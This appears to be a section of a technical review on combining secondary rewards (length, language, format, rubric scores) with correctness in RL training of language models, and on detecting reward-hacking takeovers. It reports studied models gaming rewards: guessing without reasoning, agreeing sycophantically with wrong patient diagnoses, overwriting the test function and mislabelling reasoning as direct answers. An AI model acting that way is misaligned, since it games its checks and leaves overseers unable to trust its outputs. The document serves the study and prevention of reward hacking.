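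It is less clear why the 1.7B model failed with the same bonus at the same weight when the 4B model did not. The 4B model's critical weight was, if anything, lower at the start. It may have learned to solve problems before negative answers became common, which would have left fewer groups without a correct answer. It ended up solving half the held-out problems, while the 1.7B model solved less than a third. The difference could also be due to chance, since Li and colleagues don't say how many seeds they used.

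### How much depends on the setting

The bonuses in these runs were synthetic, and the problems were hard for the models. The 200-token threshold was also strict, because the models trained on correctness alone averaged 328 and 310 tokens. The length reward did not produce bare guesses with the 4,000-token limit that Liu and colleagues used.

The 512-token response limit also matters because it lowers the starting scores. Li and colleagues measured this effect on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model that writes long solutions. Before training, it solved 5.0 percent of the same kind of problems within 512 tokens and hit the limit on 92 percent of its attempts. It solved 54.4 percent with 4,096 tokens and 67.8 percent with 8,192. Such a tight limit makes almost any shortening look like progress early in training.

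The negative-answer result also held with longer token limits and higher starting accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B had a 1,024-token limit and an easier set of problems, of which they solved 50 and 55 percent before training. After training with equal weights, they solved 6.5 and 6.1 percent, compared with 77 percent for both models when trained on correctness alone. Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a 4,096-token limit, solved 4.4 percent after training with equal weights and 70.8 percent after training on correctness alone. The mixed-reward runs all used w = 0.5, so they confirm that equal weights are dangerous but don't show what happens at w = 0.1 with larger models or easier problems.

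The brevity bonus had more varied effects in the longer runs. On Llama-3.1-8B, where the bonus required fewer than 128 tokens, the model trained on the equal mixture learned to reason briefly rather than guess. Its accuracy was roughly 55 to 62 percent, below the 77 percent reached with correctness alone but far above what guessing would give. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the median response length dropped from 586 to 9 tokens early in training, recovered, and then swung back and forth until the end. The final accuracy of 57.9 percent would, by itself, suggest a moderate, gradual decline rather than these swings.

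One comparison method in the paper happens to show how much chance can affect the results. It takes the logarithm of each reward before adding them. When both rewards are either 0 or 1, this gives every response exactly the same GRPO advantage as the plain average, so using both methods amounts to running the same experiment twice. On the two Qwen models in the table, the two runs agree to within one percentage point. On Llama-3.1-8B with the brevity bonus, one run kept reasoning, while the other ended up guessing without reasoning, with an accuracy between 26 and 29 percent.

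With the negative-answer bonus, the 30B model's accuracy stayed within about 2 percent of the correctness-only run for most of training and then collapsed. The 4B run at w = 0.1 was safe through step 500, but it could in principle have collapsed later. At the end, its rate of negative answers was 4.1 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for correctness alone. This shows no sign that negative answers were taking over, though a rise can start late.

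### Sweeps where performance changed gradually

Other published sweeps mostly report small, gradual changes. *REC-RL* (2026) trains a model to count the objects in an image that match a description. The model first states a range and then a count, and a second reward scores the range. Of the four coefficients tested for that reward (0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0), 0.2 gave the best results, but the gain was small. The average error on the test images was 5.62 without the range reward and 5.48 at 0.2. Results were worse at 1.0, particularly because of some very large errors. If the count reward has a coefficient of 1, the best and worst settings correspond to w = 0.17 and w = 0.5.

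A pilot study in *Auxiliary Clues Aware's Geometry Problem Solving* (2026) had a similar result. It trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that reads images, on geometry problems and varied the reward for using auxiliary constructions from 0 to 0.5. Moderate values helped, but performance declined above 0.2, probably because the extra reward interfered with learning to answer correctly.

In both cases the second reward is close to the task, since a good range requires rough counting and a useful construction is a step towards a solution. A model that gives up on the problem gains little from such a reward, so one would expect the reward to interfere with learning the task rather than replace it. These sweeps are good evidence that a small helpful term can have a broad safe range, but not that a length bonus would be safe. They also compare final averages, which can look smooth even if individual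 runs changed abruptly.

Reducing a term's weight can cause exploitation if that term was preventing the system from exploiting another. The music system in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) learned from three rewards with equal coefficients: one for fitting the melody, one for obeying musical rules, and one from a second network that judges whether the music sounds real. Doubling the melody coefficient changed little. Doubling the second network's coefficient, which raised its share of the total weight from a third to a half, made the harmony noticeably worse. The clear case of reward hacking came when the researchers removed the reward for obeying rules altogether. With only the coefficients 0 and 1 for that reward, we can't tell whether the change between them is gradual.

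A weight that is useful early in training can do damage if it is kept for too long. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent trained on both an outcome reward for the final result and a process reward for the intermediate steps. With a fixed process weight, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward declined after update 30. The agent used up its allowance of interactions before delivering a result in 44.1 percent of attempts, against 0.3 percent when trained on the outcome reward alone. Lowering the process weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 brought the average score on three kinds of task to 0.568, close to the 0.559 of outcome-only training, and gave a higher score than outcome-only training on a fourth kind.

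Such a schedule suits a term that encourages useful habits early in training and overuse later. It is a poor fit for brevity on hard problems, where the shortcut increases reward most before the model has learned the task. In that case, it would make more sense to start the weight at zero and raise it once the success rate is high.

Not every added term does harm. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) compares training with and without a weighted reward for the quality of the written reasoning, such as whether it influences the final answer. With this reward, accuracy stayed at the level of correctness-only training and the reasoning became clearer. On tasks where the starting model was almost never right, it did not reliably improve accuracy.

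### A partial reward for agreeing with the user

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built a mixed reward that resembles a common flaw in human feedback. Qwen3-4B answered patients' medical questions, each of which ended with a leading question that suggested a diagnosis. Half of the suggestions were right. An answer earned 1 if it was consistent with a physician's, 0.5 if it was wrong but agreed with the patient, and 0 otherwise. The reward was the same in every run.

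When the patient is wrong, no answer can both be correct and agree with the patient, and the rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0.5 for agreement correspond to w = 1/3. Agreeing then gives a higher expected reward whenever the model would find the right answer less than half the time. The starting model's success rate on the training questions averaged 25 percent. In runs covering ten seeds, the model gradually came to accept wrong suggestions more often over the 400 training steps, and its final rate was about 22 or 23 percentage points above that of a model trained without the loophole. The model also began using phrases that tell the patient they are absolutely right, which the reward did not directly reinforce.

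Wong and colleagues call this strategy suboptimal because a correct answer always earns more than agreement. That is true for a model that knows the answer, but a model with a success rate of 25 percent earns more by agreeing. Agreeing every time earns 0.75 on average, since half the suggestions are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0.5. Ignoring the suggestions earns at most about 0.44. Agreeing also raises the share of correct answers during training from 25 to 50 percent, so some sycophancy might appear even without a partial reward. The baseline can't test this because it appears to remove the leading questions along with the 0.5. A run with the same leading questions and a partial reward of zero would show how much the 0.5 contributes, and runs at 0.1 or 0.25 would show whether the effect grows with the partial reward.

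### Changing something other than the weight

Even when the reward is fixed, the difficulty of the problems can determine whether reward hacking takes over. In a second environment, Wong and colleagues let the same model overwrite the function that tests its programs, which earned as much reward as a correct solution. They trained it on three sets of 992 problems, which it initially solved 20, 38 and 49 percent of the time. All ten runs on the hardest set ended in reward hacking, but only six of ten did on the easiest, where the hacking also began about 70 steps later on average. They then extended the runs on the easiest set from 400 to 800 steps and saw only minor differences. In those runs, the easier problems seem to have prevented the takeover rather than delayed it.

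The agent's capability matters too. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which predates GRPO, kept each reward fixed and varied factors such as model size and training time. Some of the rewards contained the right goals with the wrong relative weights. More capable agents often earned more of the training reward and less of the true one, and in some cases behaviour changed abruptly at a certain level of capability. The Qwen results partly contradict this, because the larger model resisted the negative-answer bonus at w = 0.1. Greater capability helps a model find an exploit, but it also raises the success rate that the exploit must beat.

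The same treatment can delay a takeover in one model and change its extent in another. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on 2,000 arithmetic solutions, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent cheated the test program, and then applied reinforcement learning with a fixed reward. Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80 percent of the time in all three cases, so the share of cheating examples affected only the timing. Qwen2.5-3B ended up cheating about 19 percent of the time after the 5 percent mixture and at least 45 percent after the other two. A designer therefore can't assume that a lower weight will only delay a takeover because it did on Qwen3-1.7B, or that it will prevent one because it did on another model.

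### Running and reading a sweep

A sweep should begin with a run at w = 0 that has the same starting model, prompts, token limit and number of steps as the other runs. The starting model itself is a poor substitute for this run, because even the collapsed models in the 4B brevity runs had nearly three times its pass@4.

The run at w = 0 also helps the designer choose the other weights, because the success rates of the starting and finished models each give a critical weight. For Qwen3-1.7B with the negative-answer bonus, these are about 0.04 and 0.23. A useful sweep includes at least one weight below both, one between them and one above both, for example 0.02, 0.1 and 0.3. Evenly spaced weights from 0.1 upwards miss the range most likely to be safe.

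During each run, the designer scores both rewards separately on held-out prompts and counts all four combinations. Here are the final counts for Qwen3-4B with the brevity bonus, calculated from the rates that Li and colleagues report.

| Held-out responses | Starting model | w = 0 | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 0.3% | 11.8% | 20.0% | 20.7% |
| Correct and long | 4.6% | 38.5% | 0% | 0% |
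| Wrong and short | 0.8% | 8.1% | 80.0% | 79.3% |
| Wrong and long | 94.3% | 41.6% | 0% | 0% |

Responses that earn both rewards became almost twice as common (first row), but only because the model guessed on every problem and some guesses were right, so the increase does not show that the bonus worked. The share of short responses that are correct reflects this guessing, falling from 59 percent at w = 0 to about 20 percent at the other weights. It is best to compare this share within groups of problems of similar difficulty, because a model trained on correctness alone tends to give short responses on easy problems, which raises the share at w = 0.

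Average accuracy can also hide a collapse when most problems are hard. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on the hard Big-Math problems, of which it solved about 6 percent before training. Rewarding correctness alone raised this to 20.1 percent, and rewarding an equal mixture of correctness and brevity raised it to 17.2 percent. Accuracy was only about three points lower with the mixture, but half of that model's responses had no more than 8 tokens. Sorting the held-out problems by how often the w = 0 model solves them helps show whether a model is guessing, because a guessing model will do much worse on the problems that the w = 0 model almost always gets right. The same split shows whether the takeover started on the hard problems and whether it has reached the easy ones.

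Each weight needs several seeds. On Wong and colleagues' easiest problems, a designer who trained only one model would have seen no takeover four times in ten. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, which describes the same pair of environments, also lists variation between runs as a difficulty. If three runs at some weight all show no takeover, the true chance of one could still be as high as 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ten such runs lower that bound to 26 percent. To save computing time, a designer can try each weight once and repeat only the runs at the weight that will be used and the next one above it.

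For each run, the designer should record whether and when a takeover happened, rather than average the final accuracies. If two runs end at 50 percent and two at 5, their mean of 27.5 percent matches none of them and makes an abrupt change look gradual. Wong and colleagues count a run as failed once shortcut responses outnumber correct ones, a criterion that also works here. Checkpoints must be frequent enough to catch a collapse and recovery like that of the 30B model.

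The hardest part is telling whether a small weight prevents the shortcut from taking over or only delays it. With an algorithm such as Dr.GRPO, the advantage of a shortcut in a group of failures is proportional to w, so lowering w from 0.5 to 0.1 can by itself make the takeover five times as slow. If every run stops at the same step, the smallest weights may look safe only because their runs were too short. Plotting the step at which each run failed against its weight helps to detect this. If failures come later as w falls, and the run with the smallest weight has not failed by the last step, that run needs more time.

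The rate of shortcut responses is also informative while it is still low, if plotted on a logarithmic scale. A shortcut can spread slowly for a long time and then very fast, so a rise from 1 to 2 percent near the end of a run is a reason to continue training, even if accuracy hasn't changed. If the rate stays flat or falls across several seeds, it is more plausible that the shortcut has been prevented.

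A quicker check is to fine-tune a copy of the starting model until about 5 percent of its responses are shortcuts, then train it at the chosen weight. If the shortcut disappears, the weight probably does more than delay it. If the shortcut spreads, the weight may still be adequate for the original model, because under GRPO the outcome can depend on how common the shortcut is at the start. In that case, the run is safe only as long as shortcuts stay rare.

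## Secondary rewards in published training recipes: language, length, format and rubrics

A weight sweep takes a lot of compute, so teams that train models often set the weights by judgement instead. Li and colleagues describe this as an engineering choice that teams tune for each project, assuming that some setting will work, and often one does. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a reasoning model on the sum of correctness and an easy second term, with equal weight on each. The model's accuracy on competition mathematics rose fivefold, although the small Qwen models collapsed at the same setting.

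The earlier condition for a shortcut to earn more reward on average than an honest attempt, w/(1 − w) > (c − g)/(1 − s), helps explain the difference. Here c is the chance that an honest attempt is correct, g is the chance that a shortcut is correct, and s is the chance that an honest attempt earns the secondary reward or, for a graded score, its average score. The recipes below differ most in 1 − s, the part of the secondary reward that a model gives up by making an honest attempt.

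### Language

DeepSeek's first reasoning model of this kind, R1-Zero, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its working. For its successor, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company added a language-consistency reward:

A = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

DeepSeek added this score directly to the other rewards and gives no separate coefficient for it. If a correct answer earns 1, perfectly consistent language counts as much as correctness, so w = 0.5 between the two. According to the report, the language reward slightly degraded performance, which DeepSeek accepted because people find the output easier to read. DeepSeek measured this effect on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, where training with the reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. Without the reward, the model's language became steadily less consistent.

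A model could earn this reward by writing nonsense in one language, but attempts to solve the problem already earned nearly all of it, which helps explain the mild result. The plotted consistency scores lie between 0.86 and 1 even without the reward, so a model could gain at most about 0.14 by abandoning the task. At equal weights, this would increase the total reward only where trying raises the chance of a right answer by less than 14 percentage points. The 7B model solved more than a third of the coding problems and about half of the mathematics problems in these tests. It could also gain the missing 0.14 while still trying to solve the problem, by replacing the stray foreign words. Some training prompts were probably much harder than the average test problem, so the calculation doesn't rule out that nonsense would have earned more on those.

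*Magistral* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, describes a smaller and stricter term. A response earns an extra 0.1 if a classifier finds the same language throughout. The correctness reward is 1, so the language term has a weight of about 0.09. Mistral also translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages. It reports very little language mixing and no loss on reasoning tasks. This suggests that a language term can work without counting as much as the answer, but the two companies trained different models on different data, so the comparison doesn't prove that the lower weight avoided the loss.

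### Length in human-feedback training

The best-documented length problem comes from an implicit reward for length in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model learns to predict which of two responses people will prefer, and the language model then trains on the reward model's scores. Raters often prefer longer answers, so the reward model learns to favour length as well as quality. The language model therefore trains on a mixture of the two whose weighting no designer chose.

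In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from length. They trained Llama-7B models with PPO, an older policy-gradient algorithm, on long-form questions (WebGPT), technical questions (Stack) and dialogue (RLCD). To separate length from quality, they compared the rewards of responses whose lengths fell in the same 20-token bin. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length and is highest at a target number of tokens. Language models simulating human raters then compared the trained models' responses with the starting model's.

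| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Preferred to the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Preferred to the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The length-only formula has no primary reward, yet training on it worked about as well as training on the learned reward. Even if the simulated raters favour long answers, that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight responses from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48 percent of comparisons, while the length-trained model averaged 118 tokens and won 56 percent. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty helped by preventing repetitive padding, so the model reached the target length by writing more descriptively. Without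 the penalty, the win rate fell to 53 percent on WebGPT and 51 percent on RLCD.

Adding an opposing length penalty worked poorly. On two of the three datasets, training with the penalty failed to increase the reward. On RLCD, the penalty cut responses from 94 to 72 tokens, but raters preferred them to those of ordinary PPO only 44 percent of the time. The researchers also balanced the lengths in the preference data to remove the bias at its source. On WebGPT, this reduced the correlation between length and the reward model's score from 0.72 to −0.13. But the reward model's accuracy in predicting preferences dropped from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, barely above chance, so most of what it had learned was evidently length.

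*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) splits the reward model's output into two scores whose sum predicts the human preference. An extra training term pushes one score towards perfect correlation with length and the other towards none. *ODIN* then discards the length score and trains the language model on the other. At a given length, the resulting models received better ratings than models trained with a penalty of α per token, and there was no α to tune. The method is useful when designers regard a preference for length as an error, but less so when they want brevity for its own sake. It may also remove useful information if some questions need long answers.

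### Length in reasoning models

Reasoning models can use thousands of tokens on one problem, so designers now reward short responses more often. The risk has shifted from padding to guessing without reasoning, and published reward formulas differ widely in how they score guesses.

*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) subtracts αL/L_max from the reward, where L is the response's length and L_max the maximum, so the shortest response always has the smallest penalty. If α = 0.2 and an attempt uses half the maximum length, the penalty for a short guess is almost 0.1 smaller. Guessing then has a higher expected reward whenever an attempt would raise the chance of a right answer by less than about ten percentage points. The paper describes a search for a "sweet spot" in α, which by this reasoning depends on how hard the problems are for the model.

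*MAGE* (2026), which trains language agents on games and other tasks, applies no length penalty up to half the maximum length. The penalty then rises linearly to 1 at the maximum. The reward is 10 for success and −10 for failure, a difference of 20 times the largest length penalty, which is equivalent to w of about 0.05. Even if every serious attempt ran to the maximum length, giving up would earn a higher average reward only where trying raised the chance of success by less than five percentage points. Invalid actions carry a smaller penalty of 0.5.

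*INTELLECT-2* (2025) states a target length in the prompt, for example 4,000 tokens, and subtracts α from the reward for each token the response is above or below it. An 8-token guess misses that target by 3,992 tokens, so its length score is worse than that of any response between 9 and 7,991 tokens. *Train Long, Think Short* (2025) also gives the most reward near a target length and little for a trivially short response. A model can still earn these length rewards without solving the problem, but only by writing a response near the target length, and using those tokens to reason does not lower this reward.

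The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes a length penalty that depends on correctness. A correct answer loses no reward until it exceeds 25,600 tokens, while a wrong answer is penalized if it has fewer than 3,702. This removes the main incentive to guess without reasoning, because a short answer avoids the length penalty only if it is correct.

Other recipes rely on a generous length limit. The length reward in *When Rewards Disagree* (2026), a paper on video reasoning, stays at its maximum for any response within the budget and falls only in a buffer zone before the hard limit. A guess and an ordinary solution therefore get the same length reward, and 1 − s is close to zero. This fits the earlier experiments, where bare guesses appeared under a 200-token limit but not under a 4,000-token one.

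A length-related reward can also fail without lowering accuracy. Hybrid reasoning models either reason at length or answer directly. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) tested a reward from earlier work that gives 1 for a correct answer with reasoning and 2 for a correct direct answer. Wrong answers get 0 and −1 respectively. A direct answer that is right with probability a therefore gets 3a − 1 on average. If reasoning is right 90 percent of the time, it averages 0.9, and a direct answer averages more once a exceeds 0.63. But a model can average 1.7 at the same 90 percent accuracy by reasoning at length in a response that the program classifies as direct. The trained models learned to do this. Their "direct" responses grew much longer and often contained the vocabulary of reasoning, and the expected saving in tokens on AIME did not appear. The model still had to solve problems because the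 bonus went only to correct answers, but the bonus no longer rewarded brevity.

### Format

The fivefold improvement mentioned above was R1-Zero's rise in AIME accuracy from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Its reward was the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, which required the model to put its reasoning between designated tags. The KL penalty had a strength of only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty is unlikely to have kept the format reward from taking over.

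The equal-weights theorem of Li and colleagues doesn't cover the format reward, because it assumes that an honest attempt that fails earns nothing. Here, a failed attempt still earns the format reward if the model has closed its tags. If attempts and guesses both use the tags, an attempt earns 0.5 + 0.5c and a guess earns 0.5 + 0.5g. At any format weight below 1, trying earns more on average than guessing, provided that it makes a right answer more likely. Once every response in a group has the tags, they all get the same format reward, so it no longer affects the advantages. R1-Zero's improvement therefore shows that the format reward did not keep the model from learning the task, but it doesn't show how accurate the model would have become without that reward.

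*R3S* (2026), which trains models to reason in several languages, gives a reward of 1 for a well-formed correct answer, 0.1 for a well-formed wrong one and 0 for anything else. A well-formed response follows the required format, stays in the target language and avoids degenerate repetition. This is equivalent to w = 0.1, with correctness counted only in well-formed responses. The 0.1 bonus could still favour guessing slightly, because a long attempt has more chances to repeat itself or switch language. If honest attempts are well formed 80 percent of the time and guesses always are, guessing earns more reward on average when trying raises the share of well-formed correct answers by less than about two percentage points.

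A small format bonus can have a large influence on the hardest prompts, because GRPO's normalization cancels the bonus's weight when no answer in a group is correct. This is useful while the model is learning the required format. It becomes harmful only if the easiest way to keep to the format is to stop reasoning.

More elaborate format rewards come closer to measuring the substance of a response, which makes them harder to check. The video-reasoning recipe in *When Rewards Disagree* gives a format score of 0.5 for the basic tags and 1 for a reasoning section that includes all the prescribed steps. A model could learn to write out the steps without using them to reach its answer. A format term can also be too weak to matter, as in the Dr.GRPO tool-calling runs of Liu and colleagues.

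### Rubrics and judge scores

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response, such as correctness, completeness and clarity. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes the usual way to turn a rubric into a reward. A judge, often another language model, scores the response on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of the scores. The survey describes exploitation as overfitting to one fixed version of the rubric. One proposed countermeasure is to drop criteria at random during training.

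Summing many criteria can give the easy ones a large combined weight. If a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and only one is correctness, the other nine have a combined weight of w = 0.9. Suppose that trying to solve the problem raises the chance of a right answer by 50 percentage points. A polished response that does not try will still earn more on average if it scores 6 percentage points higher across the other nine criteria. A designer might never choose w = 0.9 for a single bonus but could easily reach it by adding sensible items to a checklist.

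*LongTraceRL* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison because it includes training runs with and without a summed term. The models answered questions about 128,000 tokens of documents, and each answer required following a chain of eight links between entities such as people and places. The secondary reward was the share of the chain's entities that a response mentioned, divided by the highest share in its group. Lin, Zhang and colleagues used w = 0.3 and trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking in three ways. The table gives its score on AA-LCR, the hardest of their five benchmarks for this model, and its average over all five.

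| Training reward | AA-LCR | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.2 | 53.3 |
| Correctness only | 34.0 | 53.7 |
| Plain weighted sum | 37.0 | 57.1 |
| Entity reward only for correct answers | 41.8 | 59.0 |

The plain sum did better than correctness alone, although it rewarded wrong answers for naming the right entities. Lin and colleagues emphasize that it did worse than the version that gives the entity reward only to correct answers, and they attribute this to a bias towards listing entities. Their evidence for this is weak. The plain sum produced a higher combined reward, but the same responses would score higher under a rule that also rewards wrong answers, even if behaviour hadn't changed. A model that had learned to list entities should also have had a higher entity score than the other model, but the plain-sum model's score was lower. The plain-sum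 model may have learned more slowly because some of the reward went to wrong answers. Lin and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each run, which could hide a decline late in training.

The reward for naming the right entities is a mild term for the same reason that the tag reward was. A response that follows the chain will usually mention the entities in it, so the model loses little of the entity reward by trying to answer.

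Judges of general quality have caused clearer problems. *CLARity* (2025) uses a language model to reward consistent reasoning, and normally adds this reward only after a first stage of training. When the researchers skipped that stage, responses became much shorter and another judge rated their quality lower. The researchers concluded that the model had learned to give simple, superficial reasoning, and perhaps to hide complex reasoning, because the judge found less to criticize in it. In this case, attempting a fuller argument could lower the reward, since a long argument has more places for an inconsistency.

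Judges can also reward long answers. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) trained agents for social interactions in which a language model scored their progress towards a goal. In early runs, the agents wrote long answers without improving their strategy. The researchers then multiplied the judge's score by a length factor between 0 and 1, so that conciseness could not make up for a bad answer. Similarly, an agent in *What Broke & Why* raised a summed reward for good behaviour while its answers got worse.

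DeepSeek had similar trouble in the second stage of training R1, where learned reward models scored helpfulness and safety on general prompts. The helpfulness score could keep rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell, so DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. By contrast, the language term in the same report did little harm at a high nominal weight.

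### Mild and harmful terms compared

The next table compares six of these cases on three properties that might predict the outcome: whether a model can earn the secondary reward without doing the task, whether honest attempts at the task also earn it, and whether the primary reward still varies enough for the model to learn from it.

| Term | Earned without the task? | Earned by honest attempts? | Primary reward varies? | Result |
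|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, DeepSeek-R1 | Easily | Almost fully | Yes | Slight loss in coding |
| Reasoning tags, R1-Zero | Easily | Yes, once learned | Yes | Large gain in accuracy |
| Entities, LongTraceRL | Partly | Often | Yes | Better than correctness alone |
| Under 200 tokens, Qwen3-1.7B | Easily | Rarely | Little at first | Collapse into guessing |
| Length in RLHF, WebGPT | Easily | Yes | Little apart from length | Nearly all reward gain from length |
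| Helpfulness score, DeepSeek-R1 | Easily | Yes | No correctness reward on these prompts | Worse programming |

A model can nearly always earn the secondary reward easily without doing the task, so this measure does little to distinguish these cases. The column on honest attempts distinguishes them better, as long as it includes attempts that fail. A response can be both short and correct, but Qwen3-1.7B rarely managed both. An honest attempt can meet the language and tag requirements with almost no extra effort, even when its answer is wrong, which is why equal weights did so little damage.

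Variation in the primary reward matters for the last two rows because a model can write longer answers or earn higher helpfulness scores without abandoning the task, but these rewards can account for most of the training signal when little else distinguishes the responses. Together, the last two properties explain both the mild cases and the bad ones, but not the hybrid reasoning models, which kept answering correctly while exploiting the definition of a direct answer. A designer also has to check whether a response can earn the secondary reward without having the property that the reward is supposed to measure.

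The comparison is limited as evidence because the models, tasks and algorithms differ from row to row, and the properties were easier to identify once the results were known. Teams are also more likely to publish recipes that worked, so mild cases are probably overrepresented. None of these recipes comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so the published reward weights reveal little about how the developers of the leading closed models combine rewards.

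## Noticing a takeover and trying to reverse it

A weight from a calculation or a published recipe may be wrong for a particular run, so a designer has to watch for a takeover while the model trains. The average combined reward is a poor way to detect one, because it can rise throughout a takeover.

### Why the combined reward hides the failure

The table shows an invented run with rewards for correctness and brevity, and the combined reward at two different weights.

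| Step | Correct | Short | Combined reward, w = 0.5 | Combined reward, w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 40% | 30% | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 200 | 25% | 80% | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| 300 | 12% | 100% | 0.56 | 0.21 |

Accuracy peaks at step 100 and then falls by 28 points, but at equal weights the combined reward keeps rising. If w is the weight of the secondary reward, a gain in that reward can offset a loss of correctness up to w/(1 − w) times as large in the combined reward. Between steps 100 and 300, the share of short responses rises by 70 points. This rise can offset an accuracy loss of up to 70 points at w = 0.5, but less than 8 points at w = 0.1.

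With a small weight, a falling combined reward is therefore a useful warning of a takeover, but a takeover can also happen while the combined reward rises, especially if the starting model rarely succeeds and has little accuracy to lose. For example, the combined reward doubled as Qwen3-1.7B collapsed into negative answers at w = 0.1.

### What to watch

The most useful plot shows the two rewards separately, together with the share of shortcut responses. Training already scores every response on both rewards, so counting those that earn A and fail P requires no extra scoring. This count usually gives an earlier warning than accuracy or the variance of the secondary reward. If 0.2 percent of responses are shortcuts, ten batches of 256 contain about five of them, and at 1 percent they contain about 26. At that stage, accuracy can have dropped by less than one point, which a held-out test would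 miss. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives a margin of error of 4.4 points for a score near 50 percent on 500 questions. On 36 questions, the margin is 16.3 points.

Each secondary reward should be plotted separately. Li and colleagues trained the two Qwen models on the sum of rewards for correctness, brevity and negative answers. Brevity took over first, then negative answers, until every response earned both bonuses and fewer than 2 percent were correct. If only the total of the two bonuses had been plotted, the two takeovers could have looked like a single steady rise.

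Response length is another warning sign that is easy to track. It fell sharply in the brevity runs and rose when reward models favoured long answers, so a change in either direction matters. The median and the spread are more informative than the average, which can look normal when a model answers half the prompts with bare guesses and the rest with long solutions.

Reading sample responses shows what behavior the curves reflect. In Li and colleagues' examples, the model trained for negative answers writes a sentence of pretend reasoning and then a negative number. In both programming settings, the model prints a constant without reading the input. A few dozen responses are enough to recognize such patterns if they include some that earned A but failed P and some to problems that the model used to solve. Verma recommends saving complete responses with the score on each component and the version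 of the reward code, so that researchers can search old data for a newly discovered shortcut. To save space, they can keep every evaluation response and only a sample of the training responses.

These checks work best for shortcuts that someone has thought of. Divergence from the starting model, measured on the trained model's own text, is a more general signal. Suppose a response the starting model gives once in a million attempts now makes up 5 percent of the output. The divergence on the trained model's text is then at least 0.49. On the starting model's text, the increase in this response alone adds at most 0.05, however unlikely the response was before training, because that text almost never contains it. Li and colleagues prove general versions of both bounds. Learning to solve problems also increases the divergence, so a jump is a reason to read samples but does not prove that anything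 is wrong.

Verma also warns that rewards and test scores can lag behind changes in the model, by 50 to 100 steps in the runs described in the book, so a few flat evaluations mean little. But if the reward rises while held-out accuracy falls, Verma advises stopping the run and inspecting the reward.

### A search agent that scored higher as it got worse

Verma learned this from training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. The reward was a sum of five parts. Correctness, measured by word overlap with the reference answer, had a weight of 1.00. The agent also earned reward for grounding, meaning using words from the passages it retrieved, and lost reward for making many tool calls, repeating queries and writing malformed calls. The book gives the other four weights only as symbols, so readers can't calculate w for this run.

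| Step | Training score | Held-out exact match | Other observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | About 26.8% | Grounding improving |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | About 19.9% | Grounding about 88%, about one query |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | Poor | Responses grew too long and ran into the limit |
| 1,416 | Collapsed again | Poor | Maximum length had been doubled |

Accuracy had already fallen by step 1,000, by these figures, though Verma writes that reward and accuracy diverged at step 1,302, when the run visibly broke down. Someone comparing the reward and accuracy curves could have stopped the run at least 300 steps earlier. Verma first blamed the length limit and doubled it, but the run collapsed again because the reward had not changed.

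The account is also inconsistent about how much the agent searched. The text describes an agent that searched a lot to collect behavioural points, but the timeline gives about one query at step 1,000. The lower figure fits the reward better, since each call was penalised, and it may explain why accuracy fell. Some of the questions require finding one fact and then searching for another, which an agent that searches once can't do, though it could still earn the grounding reward by quoting the passage it retrieved.

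Verma then changed the reward so that the four behavioural terms counted only to the extent that the answer was correct, and reports that the hacking stopped. It is unclear how much this improved accuracy. The best agent trained with this gated reward averaged 30.8 percent in one evaluation with 500 questions per dataset and about 23.1 percent in another, a conflict Verma acknowledges but does not resolve. The lower figure is below the ungated agent's 26.8 percent at step 500, though the evaluations may not be comparable. The gated agent also used a different method of limiting updates.

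In a later comparison, a run without the gate survived but did worse, so the plain sum did not always lead to collapse. A run on correctness alone did collapse, making too many tool calls, and Verma stopped it at about step 600. Verma suggests it probably collapsed because it had only one reward, whereas several different rewards rarely stop giving a signal at the same time. The behavioural terms thus seem to have helped sustain the training signal while also giving the agent something to exploit. The experiments that removed one term at a time can't show which of these terms the agent exploited, because one ran out of memory, one was paused and one had not started.

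This is one practitioner's self-published account, and the chapters on the run don't report the number of seeds or the size of the evaluation. Verma calculates that defending a five-point difference between two methods takes about 16 seeds per method. The run clearly illustrates what to look for, but it is weak evidence about how often a linear reward fails or how much a gate helps.

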